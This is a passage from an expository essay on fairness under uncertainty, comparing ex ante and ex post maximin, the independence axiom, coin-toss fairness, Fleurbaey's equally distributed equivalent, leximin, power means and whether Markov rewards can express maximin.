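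The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer Atlanta once there is an 80% chance of California in both plans. This violates independence.

Ex ante maximin and the product in the last column both give this pattern. Garrabrant's proposal, *geometric rationality*, ranks prospects by the geometric mean of several expected utilities. For two people with equal weights, this is the square root of the product, so it gives the same ranking as the product. The geometric mean is less extreme than maximin, because a large enough gain for Bob can outweigh a loss for Alice even when she is worse off. Garrabrant thinks an individual can reasonably treat their own conflicting preferences in the same way.

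Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, gives an example with higher stakes, in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and a war could leave both with a utility of 0, so they consider building a single AI to replace them.

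If the new AI maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will put everything into one goal. With equal weights, it will choose the goal that is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. For example, if paperclips would succeed with probability 0.90 and staples with 0.91, the new AI would make only staples, and the paperclip AI would refuse to merge. Both might accept an AI that gave each goal about an even chance of being chosen. But that AI would have to prefer choosing at random between the goals to pursuing either one for certain, which no expected utility maximiser does. Adjusting the weights can only make the AI indifferent between the goals, and then it has no reason to randomise.

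One reply is that the two AIs could toss a coin they both trust and then build an ordinary AI that pursues the winner's goal. This gives each an even chance without creating an agent that violates the axioms. They still need a way to ensure the loser accepts the result.

### Why not toss again?

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) describes a mother who has two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it directly to either child. Abby wins, but Ben points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abby the treat, so by her own standards she should toss again.

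The economist Peter Hammond had made this objection to Diamond in 1983. As Fleurbaey summarises it, another toss would always be fairer, which seems absurd. Before the toss, A and B are worth 0 and M is worth 5, so the foundation tosses the coin. It lands on heads, so the foundation is about to give Ida the scholarship. If the foundation considers only what can still happen, it faces the same choice as before. Giving Ida the scholarship is worth 0 and another toss is worth 5, so it tosses again. It reasons the same way after every toss and never awards the scholarship.

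The owner of the coin could make money from this by charging a small fee. The foundation would pay to exchange A for M, the toss would leave it with A or B, and it would then be willing to pay again.

In 1988, Hammond published a general version of the argument, which the online essay *On The Independence Axiom* explains. His version relies on two conditions. *Dynamic consistency* requires agents to carry out the plans they make. *Consequentialism*, which is unrelated to the moral theory of that name, requires their choices to depend only on what can still happen. Hammond proved that an agent who satisfies both must also satisfy independence, so a supporter of ex ante maximin has to reject at least one of the two conditions.

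In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three ways of dealing with a conflict between a plan and later preferences. A *myopic* agent does whatever seems best at each moment, like the foundation that keeps tossing. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. A *resolute* agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it.

Sophistication prevents endless tossing but has drawbacks. A sophisticated Alice and Bob would realise that they would want to move to Boston if the job fell through, so they would treat Boston as their real fallback, even though they think the plan with Atlanta is better. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also corrected the essay's original claim that sophisticated agents can't be money-pumped. They can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, even when they know every offer in advance.

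### Do past chances count?

The mother in Machina's example is resolute and tells Ben that he has had his chance. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has already faced is used up but still relevant.

*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) gives this position a formal basis. It changes Harsanyi's axioms to allow for ex ante fairness and shows that social welfare then has a quadratic form, such as the product of two people's expected utilities. Fleurbaey explains that Epstein and Segal avoid Hammond's problem by letting decisions depend on the past, so whether a toss is needed can depend on whether one has already taken place.

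The mother is right by her own standards, because a second toss never raises the lowest expected utility when we evaluate the whole plan. Suppose the foundation plans to toss again if Ida wins the first toss, but not if Tom does. Ida then needs to win twice, which has a probability of ¼, so her expected utility is 2.5 and Tom's is 7.5. The lowest expected utility has fallen from 5 to 2.5. If the foundation tossed again whoever won, both candidates would still have an expected utility of 5.

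Garrabrant defends Alice and Bob in the same way. Suppose Bob doesn't get the job, and someone offers to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They refuse, so nobody can pump them for money. Garrabrant calls them *updateless*, because they still take into account the possibilities in which Bob got the job. He thinks they should follow the plan they would have made beforehand, even if they never discussed it. In a comment that *On The Independence Axiom* discusses, he suggests that every argument for expected utility assumes that once we observe something, we stop caring about possibilities in which we would have observed something else.

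There are several objections to this. One, made by Gustafsson and summarised by a commenter on the essay, is that when the time comes to act, resolute agents either go against their current preferences, which seems irrational, or have changed their preferences and are no longer defending the original ones. The mother has a good answer, which is that she always wanted to give the treat to the winner of one fair toss and still does. But this means that her preferences are about more than who gets the treat.

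The couple's case is harder to defend. With the utilities above, Bob was unlucky not to get the job and has a utility of 1, while Alice has 5. The plan makes things worse for him because of how happy he would have been in California. If he agreed to the plan, Alice can reasonably hold him to it. If they never discussed it, it's much less clear why a job that Bob didn't get should count against him. In practice, Bob might do better to move to Boston and compensate Alice in some other way, but Garrabrant assumes that no efficient compensation is possible.

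Counting past chances also requires deciding how far back to go. If Tom has lost five earlier scholarship draws, an equal chance in this one may no longer seem fair. Harsanyi's lottery of birth takes this to the extreme by starting before anyone exists. An artificial agent would also need a record of past draws. As with the catering robot in section 2, a Markov reward could depend on an earlier draw only if the designer included that draw in the state.

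### When everyone ends up worse off

Ex ante maximin's main advantage is that it respects ex ante Pareto. But a group that applies the rule afresh at each step can lose this advantage.

Suppose the foundation can still replace the scholarship after the toss with two small grants (option C), which give each candidate a utility of 4. Before the toss, the lowest expected utility is 5 with the coin and 4 with the grants, so the foundation tosses. After the toss, the loser would get 0 from the scholarship, so ex ante maximin now recommends the grants. Both candidates therefore get 4 whichever way the coin lands, although each would have had an expected utility of 5 if the foundation had stuck to the result.

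The outcome is even worse if holding the toss lowers each candidate's utility by, say, 0.5. Beforehand, the lowest expected utility from the toss is still 4.5, more than the 4 from the grants, so the foundation goes ahead and then gives out the grants. Each candidate ends up with 3.5 whichever way the coin lands, even though the foundation maximised the lowest expected utility at every step. Choosing the grants at the start would have given both of them 4.

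Gustafsson has raised this kind of objection to ex ante prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people whose expected utility is low. The objection is strongest against a myopic agent. A sophisticated foundation would choose the grants immediately and avoid the cost of the toss, but each candidate would still get 4 instead of the 4.5 they could expect from a binding toss. A resolute foundation would hold the toss and keep to the result.

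Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, relates the two main kinds of rule to when the decision is made. He considers rules that choose from a set of possible utilities for the group and never pick an option when another would make everyone better off. If everyone's expected utility is the same whether the decision comes before or after the uncertainty is resolved, the rule must be utilitarian.

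Myerson's other theorem assumes that deciding early can raise people's expected utilities but never lower them, and that removing an option the rule wouldn't choose doesn't affect its choice. Under these assumptions, the rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. This suggests a reason to apply egalitarian rules early, when people can still share risks, and not to reopen the decision later. In the scholarship example with a free toss, the benefit of deciding early is the difference between 4 and 5.

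### What people do when they learn more

In *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2020), Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues tested whether people keep to a fair plan once they know more about how chance has turned out. Their 702 participants divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. Each lottery had 20 tickets. A computer had already assigned ten, often unequally, and the participant assigned the other ten. The family with the winning ticket received $10 through the charity GiveDirectly.

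If the computer gave eight tickets to the first family and two to the second, for example, a participant could equalise the chances by giving two to the first and eight to the second, so that each family had ten. In some rounds, participants later learned that the winning ticket was one of theirs, but not which one. The computer's tickets could no longer win, so the first family now had a 20% chance and the second had 80%. Participants who wanted equal chances from then on had to redistribute their own tickets, five to each family.

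Participants in a group that had previously seen only the first kind of decision changed 68.3% of their choices when they unexpectedly got the opportunity, and 71.1% of those changes were to an even split. Across the four main groups, the most common pattern, in 44.3% of cases, was to equalise the overall chances first and then switch to an even split. Participants equalised the overall chances and kept to that decision in only 17.2% of cases.

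Switching undermines the original aim. Suppose the computer gives its ten tickets to the first family and the participant gives the other ten to the second, so each family has a 50% chance. If the participant switches to an even split whenever one of their own tickets has won, the first family's overall chance is 50% + 25% = 75%.

Participants seemed to care about these choices. Some could raise the prize from $10 to $15 by giving all their tickets to the family they had treated less generously, but they refused 47% of the time.

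The results so far could mean that people want to stick to their plans but give in to temptation. If so, they should welcome a way to prevent themselves from switching. Andreoni and colleagues offered one to 72 participants who had already had two opportunities to revise their choices. The participants chose to commit 40.6% of the time, chose to stay flexible 30.2% of the time, and were indifferent otherwise. But commitment was least popular among those who had switched to an even split at both opportunities. They chose it only 17% of the time and chose flexibility more than half the time.

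Another 46 participants gave instructions in advance for what to do if one of their tickets won. They asked for an even split in 57% of cases and kept the overall chances equal in only 16%. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people follow a simple rule of treating equal claims equally and apply it to whatever uncertainty remains. When participants explained their revisions, none mentioned a conflict with their earlier choices, and some wrote that they had used the same reasoning both times.

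These participants behave more like Ben than like his mother. A designer therefore can't assume that people who favour equal chances will accept the results, though this doesn't show that Ben is right. Andreoni and colleagues see the same tension in health insurance. It may seem fair to let everyone buy insurance at a fair price before they become ill, and also to make insurers cover uninsured people at an affordable price after they become ill. But people who expect this have less reason to buy insurance while healthy.

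### Making the draw part of the outcome

We could also keep independence and change what counts as an outcome. The mother cares about how her children get the treat as well as who gets it. "Abby gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abby gets the treat because her mother picked her" are then different outcomes, and the axioms allow the mother to prefer the first.

John Broome defended this approach, proposing that unfairness harms the person who suffers it, so that person's utility should already include it. For example, suppose that losing the scholarship without a fair draw has a utility of −2 instead of 0. Option A then gives (10, −2), B gives (−2, 10), and M gives (10, 0) or (0, 10). The total is 8 for A or B and 10 for M, so even a utilitarian would now toss the coin, without violating independence. The problem of repeated tosses also disappears, because after one fair toss the loser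 no longer suffers the harm and another toss has no benefit.

Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that people may value chances themselves. If an even chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much as the kidney, giving two patients an even chance each has more total value than giving the kidney to one of them. In the scholarship example, if each candidate valued an even chance at 6, the coin toss would have a total value of 12, compared with 10 for choosing A or B.

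*Fairness and risk attitudes* finds that the main rivals to expected utility theory can explain Diamond's preference only with rather specific assumptions about how people's attitudes to risk relate to the planner's attitude to inequality. The paper's own theory needs fewer special assumptions and also allows the planner to care directly about equal chances.

Redescribing outcomes can make almost any behaviour consistent with independence. Fleurbaey calls this a classical dilemma, because an axiom that we can always rescue this way no longer excludes much. *On The Independence Axiom* criticises defences of the axiom on the same grounds. If outcomes can include any feature of the situation, no behaviour could violate the axiom. Limiting outcomes to things like money or years of life means the axiom does rule out some behaviour, but many people then violate it.

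We can rewrite any rule that gives each lottery L a value V(L), such as ex ante maximin, as an expected utility calculation. We describe every outcome x of L as "x, reached through lottery L", and give it the utility V(L). Every outcome of L then has the same utility, so the expected utility of L is V(L). For ex ante maximin, we can only do this by working out the lowest expected utility first and then assigning it to every outcome.

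Broome was aware of this danger, and held that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out arbitrary relabelling, and a fair draw seems to pass the test, since Tom has a complaint if the foundation simply picks Ida. But it also means that we can't use the axioms to decide whether a preference for coin tosses is rational, because we first have to decide whether fairness is a good reason to distinguish the outcomes.

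The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem also raises a technical problem. It requires preferences over every lottery we can construct from the outcomes, including one that yields "Ida wins a fair draw" for certain, even though a draw that Ida is certain to win isn't fair.

Redescription works best when fairness depends on something that happens, such as holding a draw. A utility function over histories can reward an agent for tossing a fair coin and respecting the result. Ex ante maximin requires more, because it also compares a 40% chance with a 45% chance, and two lotteries with different chances can produce the same history.

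## Can maximin be applied to outcomes instead of chances?

Ex ante maximin compares people's chances, which no utility function over outcomes can do. Ex post maximin instead averages the welfare of whoever is worst off in each possible outcome. This makes it an ordinary utility function, but it can rank one option above another that everyone prefers.

### The minimum as a utility function

Suppose an outcome x gives n people the utilities u₁(x), …, uₙ(x). We can define a utility function for the group as

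U(x) = min(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)).

In the scholarship example from section 1, U is 0 for options A and B, and 4 for the small grants of option C. The coin toss M between A and B therefore has an expected value of 0.

Ranking lotteries by the expected value of U satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because expected values are real numbers, which are ordered. Independence holds because the expected value of pX + (1 − p)Z is p times the expected value of X plus (1 − p) times the expected value of Z. Replacing X with Y changes only the first term, so the mixture with X is better than the mixture with Y exactly when X is better than Y.

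Continuity holds because we can always find a probability that gives a mixture the value we need. For example, full scholarships for both candidates would have a U of 10. A 40% chance of full scholarships for both and a 60% chance of A is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, the same as C. So a single utility function can represent maximin, as long as we apply it to outcomes.

Maximin between certain outcomes doesn't fully determine this function. The square root of the minimum ranks those outcomes in the same order but can rank lotteries differently. In "both or neither", the lottery from section 4, both candidates get a scholarship on heads and neither does on tails. Its expected minimum is 5, which is more than the 4 from C. If we took square roots first, the lottery would be worth about 1.58 and C would be worth 2. But Ida and Tom face the same gamble, always end up equal, and both prefer the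 lottery to C, which is also how the minimum itself ranks them.

### Overriding a shared preference

Applying maximin to outcomes becomes a problem when people's outcomes differ. As noted in section 4, ex post maximin ranks the grants above the coin toss, although Ida and Tom each expect 5 from the toss and only 4 from the grants. It would do so even if the grants were worth only 0.1 to each candidate, so the foundation would give each of them 0.1 rather than hold a toss from which both expect 5.

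Milder rules also override shared preferences. A rule that adds the square roots of the candidates' utilities still ranks the grants above the toss, by 4 to about 3.16. It would choose equal grants whenever they were worth more than 2.5 to each candidate.

The same thing happens with any strictly concave function φ, which gives each extra unit of utility less weight than the one before. For such a function, φ(5) + φ(5) is greater than φ(10) + φ(0). This remains true if we lower the 5s very slightly, but both candidates would then prefer the toss. Harsanyi's theorem (section 4) leads us to expect this kind of conflict.

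Mongin and Pivato give an example in which both options lead to unequal outcomes. In the first option, a coin decides which of two people gets 81 and who gets 9. In the second, it decides who gets 64 and who gets 25. Each person gets 45 on average from the first option and 44.5 from the second. But the square roots add up to 12 in the first and 13 in the second, so the rule favours the second option even though both people prefer the first.

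A designer who doesn't want to override shared preferences can still favour the poor. Fleurbaey and Zuber keep the utilitarian sum but scale each person's utility function so that an extra pound at the poverty line adds the same amount for everyone. If everyone is averse to risk, a pound adds more below the line than above it, so moving money from someone above the line to someone below it raises the sum. This satisfies ex ante Pareto. It reduces inequality in money but doesn't give priority to people whose utility is low.

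### When everyone knows that someone will lose

Public bodies face similar choices. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) discusses the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision on whether to recommend routine breast cancer screening for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits and recommended against screening. But screening would have considerably helped some of the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

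To isolate the moral question, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. She must choose one of two medicines to give to both. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, a utility of 0.8. The second leaves one child with excellent sight, a utility of 1, and the other with a severe impairment, a utility of 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get the better result, so each has an expected utility of 0.825 from the second medicine, compared with 0.8 from the first. Ex ante Pareto therefore favours the second.

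Suppose Teresa would choose the first medicine if she knew that Adam would be the lucky one, and also if she knew that it would be Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should choose it even if she doesn't know which of them it will be. Under their *principle of full information*, if we know that we would rightly rank two options a certain way whatever the facts turned out to be, we must rank them that way before we learn the facts.

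The same reasoning applies to the scholarship. Someone who ranks (4, 4) above both (10, 0) and (0, 10) can choose the grants without knowing how the coin will land. Ida and Tom agree on the toss only because they don't know who will win. If they knew, the loser would prefer the grants. Ida and Tom also agree about the probabilities, unlike the people in section 4, whose unanimity was spurious because they agreed on a prospect only by disagreeing about its probabilities.

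The argument assumes that Teresa already prefers the equal outcome when she knows who will get what. A utilitarian would compare totals of 1.65 and 1.6 and choose the second medicine, whichever child it helped most, so full information would give them no reason to change their choice. The argument does show that someone who cares about inequality between final outcomes has a good reason not to defer to preferences based on ignorance.

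The principle also does not constrain many shared preferences. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would choose the second medicine if she knew he would be lucky and the first if she knew he wouldn't. Because her choice would depend on the facts, the principle does not determine which medicine she should choose. The same holds when two patients are certain to share the same fate.

One might object that overriding competent adults fails to respect their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make, and Teresa owns the medicine. They accept that a doctor acting as a patient's agent shouldn't recommend something the patient can expect to be harmful, but they think public officials also have a duty to distribute health fairly. Their argument from ownership is more convincing for a private donor than for a government, which gets its resources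 from the people it would be overruling.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a different doubt, arguing that the principle is not completely defined because we can refer to the same people in different ways. Ida and Tom each expect 5 from the toss. But we could also call them "the person who will win" and "the person who will lose", and the person who will lose would do better with the grants.

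On one reading, the principle favours an option only if it is better for everyone under every way of referring to them, so it doesn't favour the toss. On another reading, one suitable way of referring to them is enough. If we put the names in random order, for instance, and refer to "the first person on the list" and "the second person on the list", each would expect the group's average utility, so the principle would favour any option with a higher average. The paper concludes that this second reading amounts to a version of utilitarianism, and it defends the first, more demanding reading.

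### The equally distributed equivalent

If shared preferences should count only in some cases, we need a rule to identify those cases. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009, final version 2010), Fleurbaey keeps the Pareto principle only when there is no risk, or when everyone faces the same risk and ends up equally well off whatever happens.

He combines these with a *dominance* condition, under which one prospect is better than another if it leads to a better outcome whatever happens. Ex ante maximin violates this condition. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will benefit either high or low latitudes and harm the other, making the distribution of well-being much worse in both cases. If everyone is as likely to gain as to lose, their expected utilities may be no lower than before. A rule based only on expected utilities would then count the change as harmless, even though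 the same rule would count the result as bad whichever region gained.

Adding square roots satisfies dominance but fails when people share a risk. "Both or neither" scores ½ × 2√10 ≈ 3.16 and the small grants score 4, so the rule selects the grants even though both candidates prefer the gamble. The gamble leaves them equal whether they win or lose, so a concern about inequality doesn't justify overruling them.

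Fleurbaey's solution uses the *equally distributed equivalent*. This is the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good for the group as the actual distribution. If we measure the goodness of a distribution by adding φ of each person's utility, it is

e = φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n),

where φ⁻¹ reverses φ. With square roots, we average the roots and then square the result. For (10, 0), the average root is about 1.58, and its square is 2.5. So giving one candidate 10 and the other 0 is as good as giving both 2.5. We then rank lotteries by the expected value of e.

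| Option | Expected utilities (Ida, Tom) | Sum of square roots | Expected equivalent (square roots) | Ex post maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scholarship for Ida | (10, 0) | 3.16 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C: small grants | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| M: coin toss | (5, 5) | 3.16 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Both or neither | (5, 5) | 3.16 | 5 | 5 |

The expected equivalent respects the candidates' preference for "both or neither" over the grants, but overrides their preference for the coin toss.

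Fleurbaey proves that his conditions lead to a rule of this form. He starts with any lottery and replaces each outcome with one in which everyone has its equally distributed equivalent. By definition, this makes no outcome better or worse, so by dominance it shouldn't change the value of the lottery. Everyone now faces the same risk, so we can rank lotteries by their shared expected utility. (The full proof makes tiny adjustments to deal with ties.) Fleurbaey doesn't need to assume that the group maximises expected utility, because the averaging comes from the individuals' own expected utilities.

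This family includes ex post maximin, whose equivalent is the minimum, and utilitarianism, whose equivalent is the average. To single out maximin, Fleurbaey (2006) adds a condition called *Hammond equity*. In the simplest case, it means that narrowing the gap between two people never makes things worse if the worse-off person gains and remains no better off than the other. This is demanding because it implies, for example, that (0.2, 0.1) is at least as good as (10, 0), although one person loses 9.8 and the other gains only 0.1.

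Some rules also respect shared preferences in cases beyond the two that Fleurbaey starts with, as long as who is better off than whom is the same in every outcome. One gives the lower of two utilities a weight of ¾ and the higher a weight of ¼. If Ida will do better than Tom whatever happens, each weight always applies to the same person, so a prospect that raises both their expected utilities must score higher. In the coin toss, the result determines who gets which weight, so the rule no longer guarantees this.

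### People who are not affected

These rules have a surprising consequence for people whom a decision doesn't affect. Suppose Ida can choose between a certain utility of 4 and an even gamble between 10 and 0, and Tom's utility is the same whichever she chooses. Ex post maximin gives the following values.

| Tom's utility | Ida takes the 4 | Ida gambles | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Equal |
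| 4 | 4 | 2 | Take the 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | Take the 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | Gamble |

Whether Ida should gamble depends on Tom's utility, even though the gamble doesn't affect him and he might have died long ago. Fleurbaey takes this problem seriously and shows that it affects every inequality-averse rule that satisfies dominance, not just maximin. The following three prospects depend on a fair coin.

| Prospect | Heads (Ida, Tom) | Tails (Ida, Tom) | Expected utilities |
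|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ida gambles alone | (4.1, 2) | (0.1, 2) | (2.1, 2) |
| They share a gamble | (2.9, 2.9) | (0.9, 0.9) | (1.9, 1.9) |

Ida's solo gamble seems better than no gamble, because her expected utility is higher and nobody else is affected. No gamble seems better than the shared gamble, because both people have higher expected utility without it. The solo gamble should therefore be better than the shared one. But under maximin, the shared gamble is better whichever way the coin lands, since the lowest utility is 2.9 instead of 2 on heads and 0.9 instead of 0.1 on tails. By dominance, the shared gamble should then be better than the solo one. The same conflict arises with milder inequality aversion if we change the utilities by less than 0.1.

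So we can't keep all three of dominance, aversion to inequality, and the principle that people may take a shared risk when it benefits them and affects nobody else. Fleurbaey proves that dominance and the shared-risk principle lead to a weighted sum of expected utilities. His result is harder to dismiss than Harsanyi's theorem, because the principle applies only when those taking the risk will all win or all lose together, so we can't object that one of them is certain to lose.

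Fleurbaey offers several replies but doesn't claim to solve the problem. He points out that many people worry about leaving future generations worse off than past ones. A rule that discourages gambles that could have this result resembles familiar ideas about sustainability. Under some of his rules, later generations can take any risk that benefits them if they are certain to remain better off than their ancestors.

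He also argues that Tom's presence gives us information about the possible distributions. If Tom has 4, Ida can't raise the lowest utility above 4 by winning, but she can lower it to 0 by losing. This is correct, but it matters only to someone who already thinks that Ida's gamble should depend on how she compares with Tom.

Another reply is that evaluating outcomes is different from deciding what to allow. Preventing people from taking risks may make everyone worse off, and a rule that favours equality could then allow the gamble. We could also leave the dead out of the calculation, but the ranking of two plans could then change when someone dies, even if the plans stayed the same.

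### Other objections to judging by outcomes

Ex post maximin also conflicts with a common attitude to disasters. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill exactly one of two people, while another has an even chance of killing both or neither. Both hazards cause one death on average. If being alive has a utility of 1 and being dead 0, the expected minimum is 0 with the first hazard and ½ with the second. The first hazard is therefore worse under ex post maximin, but many people would prefer it to the risk of a larger disaster.

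Fleurbaey thinks this attitude may rest on an illusion. Giving n people a 1/n chance of all gaining $10 seems fairer than giving $10 to one of them, and he sees no reason to treat losses differently. He makes an exception for disasters that would prevent future people from existing, such as human extinction, but in that case the two hazards differ in more than how the deaths are distributed.

Diamond's coin (section 5) is also a problem, because ex post maximin ranks the toss equally with simply choosing Ida. One answer is that the loser had some time to hope. If living with an even chance of a scholarship is worth 1, the loser of the toss ends up with 1 instead of 0, and the toss becomes better than choosing Ida. Oddly, this implies that, other things being equal, the foundation should delay the toss to give both candidates longer to hope. And if the foundation never told the candidates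 about the toss, the toss would be no better than choosing Ida.

It is also unclear when an outcome is final. Mongin and Pivato describe an objection by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, who observe that an outcome in one description can be a gamble in a more detailed one. For example, each small grant might be worth 4 only on average, with an even chance of leading to a career worth 8 or one worth 0. If the two careers are independent, there is a ¼ chance that both go well, and the expected minimum is 8 × ¼ = 2.

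A training course worth 3 to each candidate is worse than the grants at first, 3 against 4, but better once we consider careers, 3 against 2. If the 3 is also an average of 6 and 0, with independent results for each candidate, the course is worth only 1.5, and the grants are better again. Each candidate's expected utility remains 4 with the grants and 3 with the course, so ex ante maximin gives the same answer at every level of detail.

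Hild, Jeffrey and Risse conclude that there is no genuine ex post alternative to the ex ante view. A supporter of ex post maximin can answer that we should take the minimum only when nothing relevant remains uncertain, such as at the end of people's lives. That avoids the problem in principle, but in practice a designer has to stop adding detail at some point, and where they stop can change which option is best.

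### Why leximin has no utility function

Leximin would improve on maximin by breaking its ties, but as noted in section 1, real numbers can't represent leximin when utilities vary continuously. This is true even with only two people.

Suppose a function f represented leximin, so that better outcomes always had higher values. For every real number x, consider the pairs (x, x + 1) and (x, x + 2). The worst-off person has x in both, and the other person does better in the second, so f(x, x + 2) must be greater than f(x, x + 1). There is a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers) between any two different real numbers, so for each x, choose one between f(x, x + 1) and f(x, x + 2).

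Now take any y greater than x. Leximin ranks (y, y + 1) above (x, x + 2), because its worst-off person is better off. So f(y, y + 1) is greater than f(x, x + 2), which means the gap for y lies entirely above the gap for x and the two contain different fractions. We would therefore need a different fraction for every real number. That is impossible, because we can arrange all the fractions in an infinite list, while Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all the real numbers.

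A ranking has a utility function exactly when it has a *countable order-dense subset*, which is a set of options that we can put in a list and that separates every better option from every worse one. *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma, 1989) describes this result as well known. Leximin has no utility function because it has too many gaps for any list to separate.

The difficulty disappears if the number of possible outcomes is finite. Suppose two people's utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 99. The function

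100 × (lower utility) + (higher utility)

then represents leximin between certain outcomes. It gives (2, 2) a value of 202, (2, 9) a value of 209 and (3, 3) a value of 303. The higher utility can't make up for a difference of 1 in the lower one, because it never exceeds 99.

The difficulty returns with lotteries, even when the list of outcomes is short. Fleurbaey extends leximin to lotteries by comparing the expected utility of the worst-off position, whoever occupies it, then that of the second worst-off position if there is a tie, and so on. Suppose the choice is between (4, 9) for certain and a lottery that yields (5, 5) with probability p and (4, 4) otherwise. If p is 0, (4, 9) is better. But if p is one in a million, the lottery is better, because the expected utility of the worst-off position is 4.000001 instead of 4. No value of p makes the two options equally good, so this version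 of leximin violates continuity.

The function above satisfies continuity, so it ranks some lotteries differently. It gives (4, 9) a value of 409 and the lottery a value of 404 + 101p, so it ranks the lottery higher only if p exceeds about 5%. Replacing 100 with a larger number would lower this threshold but never remove it.

### Approaching the minimum

When utilities are positive, we can approach maximin with *power means*. The power mean of n utilities is

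Mᵣ = ((u₁ʳ + … + uₙʳ)/n)^(1/r).

Setting r = 1 gives the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at r = 0, but as r approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean (section 5). As r falls, low utilities have more influence. The power means of (1, 9) are as follows.

| r | Power mean of (1, 9) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| ½ | 4 |
| 0 | 3 |
| −1 | 1.8 |
| −10 | 1.07 |
| Limit as r → −∞ | 1 |

Each power mean is an equally distributed equivalent, and r = ½ gives the square-root version. The value of r determines how often the rule overrides a shared preference. With r = 0.8, the coin toss is worth about 4.2, more than the grants, so the rule ranks the toss first, as Ida and Tom do. If the grants were worth 4.5 each, the rule would rank them above the toss, although both candidates would still prefer the toss.

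If r = −k with k > 0, the power mean of n people's utilities is between the lowest utility and n^(1/k) times the lowest utility. Guaranteeing that it is within 1% of the lowest utility requires a k of about 70 for two people and about 1,400 for a million.

As with Arrow's cautious choosers in section 3, the worst-off person doesn't have absolute priority for any finite k. For k = 10, the mean of (0.95, 9) is about 1.02, so this outcome is better than (1, 1) even though the worst-off person has lost 5%. But if two people start with equal utility and k = 10, no gain to one can make up for a 7% loss to the other. With the geometric mean, a large enough gain can make up for any loss that leaves the lowest utility above 0.

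Power means also depend on where we put the zero of the utility scale. The geometric mean of (1, 9) is 3, which ranks this outcome above (2.5, 2.5). Subtracting 0.9 from every utility changes the outcomes to (0.1, 8.1) and (1.6, 1.6), with geometric means of 0.9 and 1.6, and reverses the order. Maximin ranks the equal outcome higher both times. A designer who uses power means therefore has to decide which level of utility counts as zero.

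The approximations are better than maximin itself in one respect. Maximin ranks (2, 2, 2) and (2, 9, 9) equally, but every power mean with a finite r ranks the second higher, as leximin does. For any finite list of outcomes with positive utilities, a large enough k gives exactly the leximin ranking, though how large depends on the list. The smallest whole number k that ranks (1, 1) above (0.95, 9) is 14, and it rises to 69 if 0.95 is replaced with 0.99.

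## Can a reward function express maximin over time?

Ex post maximin has a utility function, but ex ante maximin doesn't (sections 5 and 6). A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward one step at a time, and designers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. A Markov reward usually can't express either kind of maximin. If the agent also keeps a record of what each person has received, a reward can express the ex post version, but no record is enough for the ex ante version.

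### Two hours of tutoring

Suppose a program assigns one hour of tutoring to either Ida or Tom on each of two days. An hour is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and there is no discounting. Both days look the same to the program, so there is only one state.

| Policy | Possible totals (Ida, Tom) | Expected totals | Ex ante maximin | Ex post maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose Ida | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
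| Always choose Tom | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each day | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | ½ |
| Take turns | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

With a coin toss each day, Ida and Tom each expect one hour. But there is an even chance that one of them gets both hours and the other gets none, so the expected minimum is half an hour.

Suppose the program receives a reward of a for choosing Ida and b for choosing Tom. Always choosing Ida has a return of 2a, and always choosing Tom has a return of 2b. These two policies are equally good under both kinds of maximin, so a must equal b. But then every policy has the same expected return, and the program has no reason to share the hours. If a and b differ, the program gets the highest return by always choosing the same person.

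If there is only one state, the program can't even take turns. Its policy chooses an action based on the state, so the program would need a calendar or a memory to act differently on the second day.

### Harsanyi's theorem for policies

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this problem is general. In the paper, an agent has several reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ, which could belong to k different people. Each policy π then has k expected returns, J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π), and a rule ranks policies by comparing these numbers. Ex ante maximin ranks policies by their lowest expected return. *Scalarizing* a rule means finding one Markov reward that ranks all policies the same way, in the same environment and with the same discount factor.

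Their Theorem 1 establishes that if any Markov reward scalarizes a rule, then some weighted sum of the individual rewards does so too:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a).

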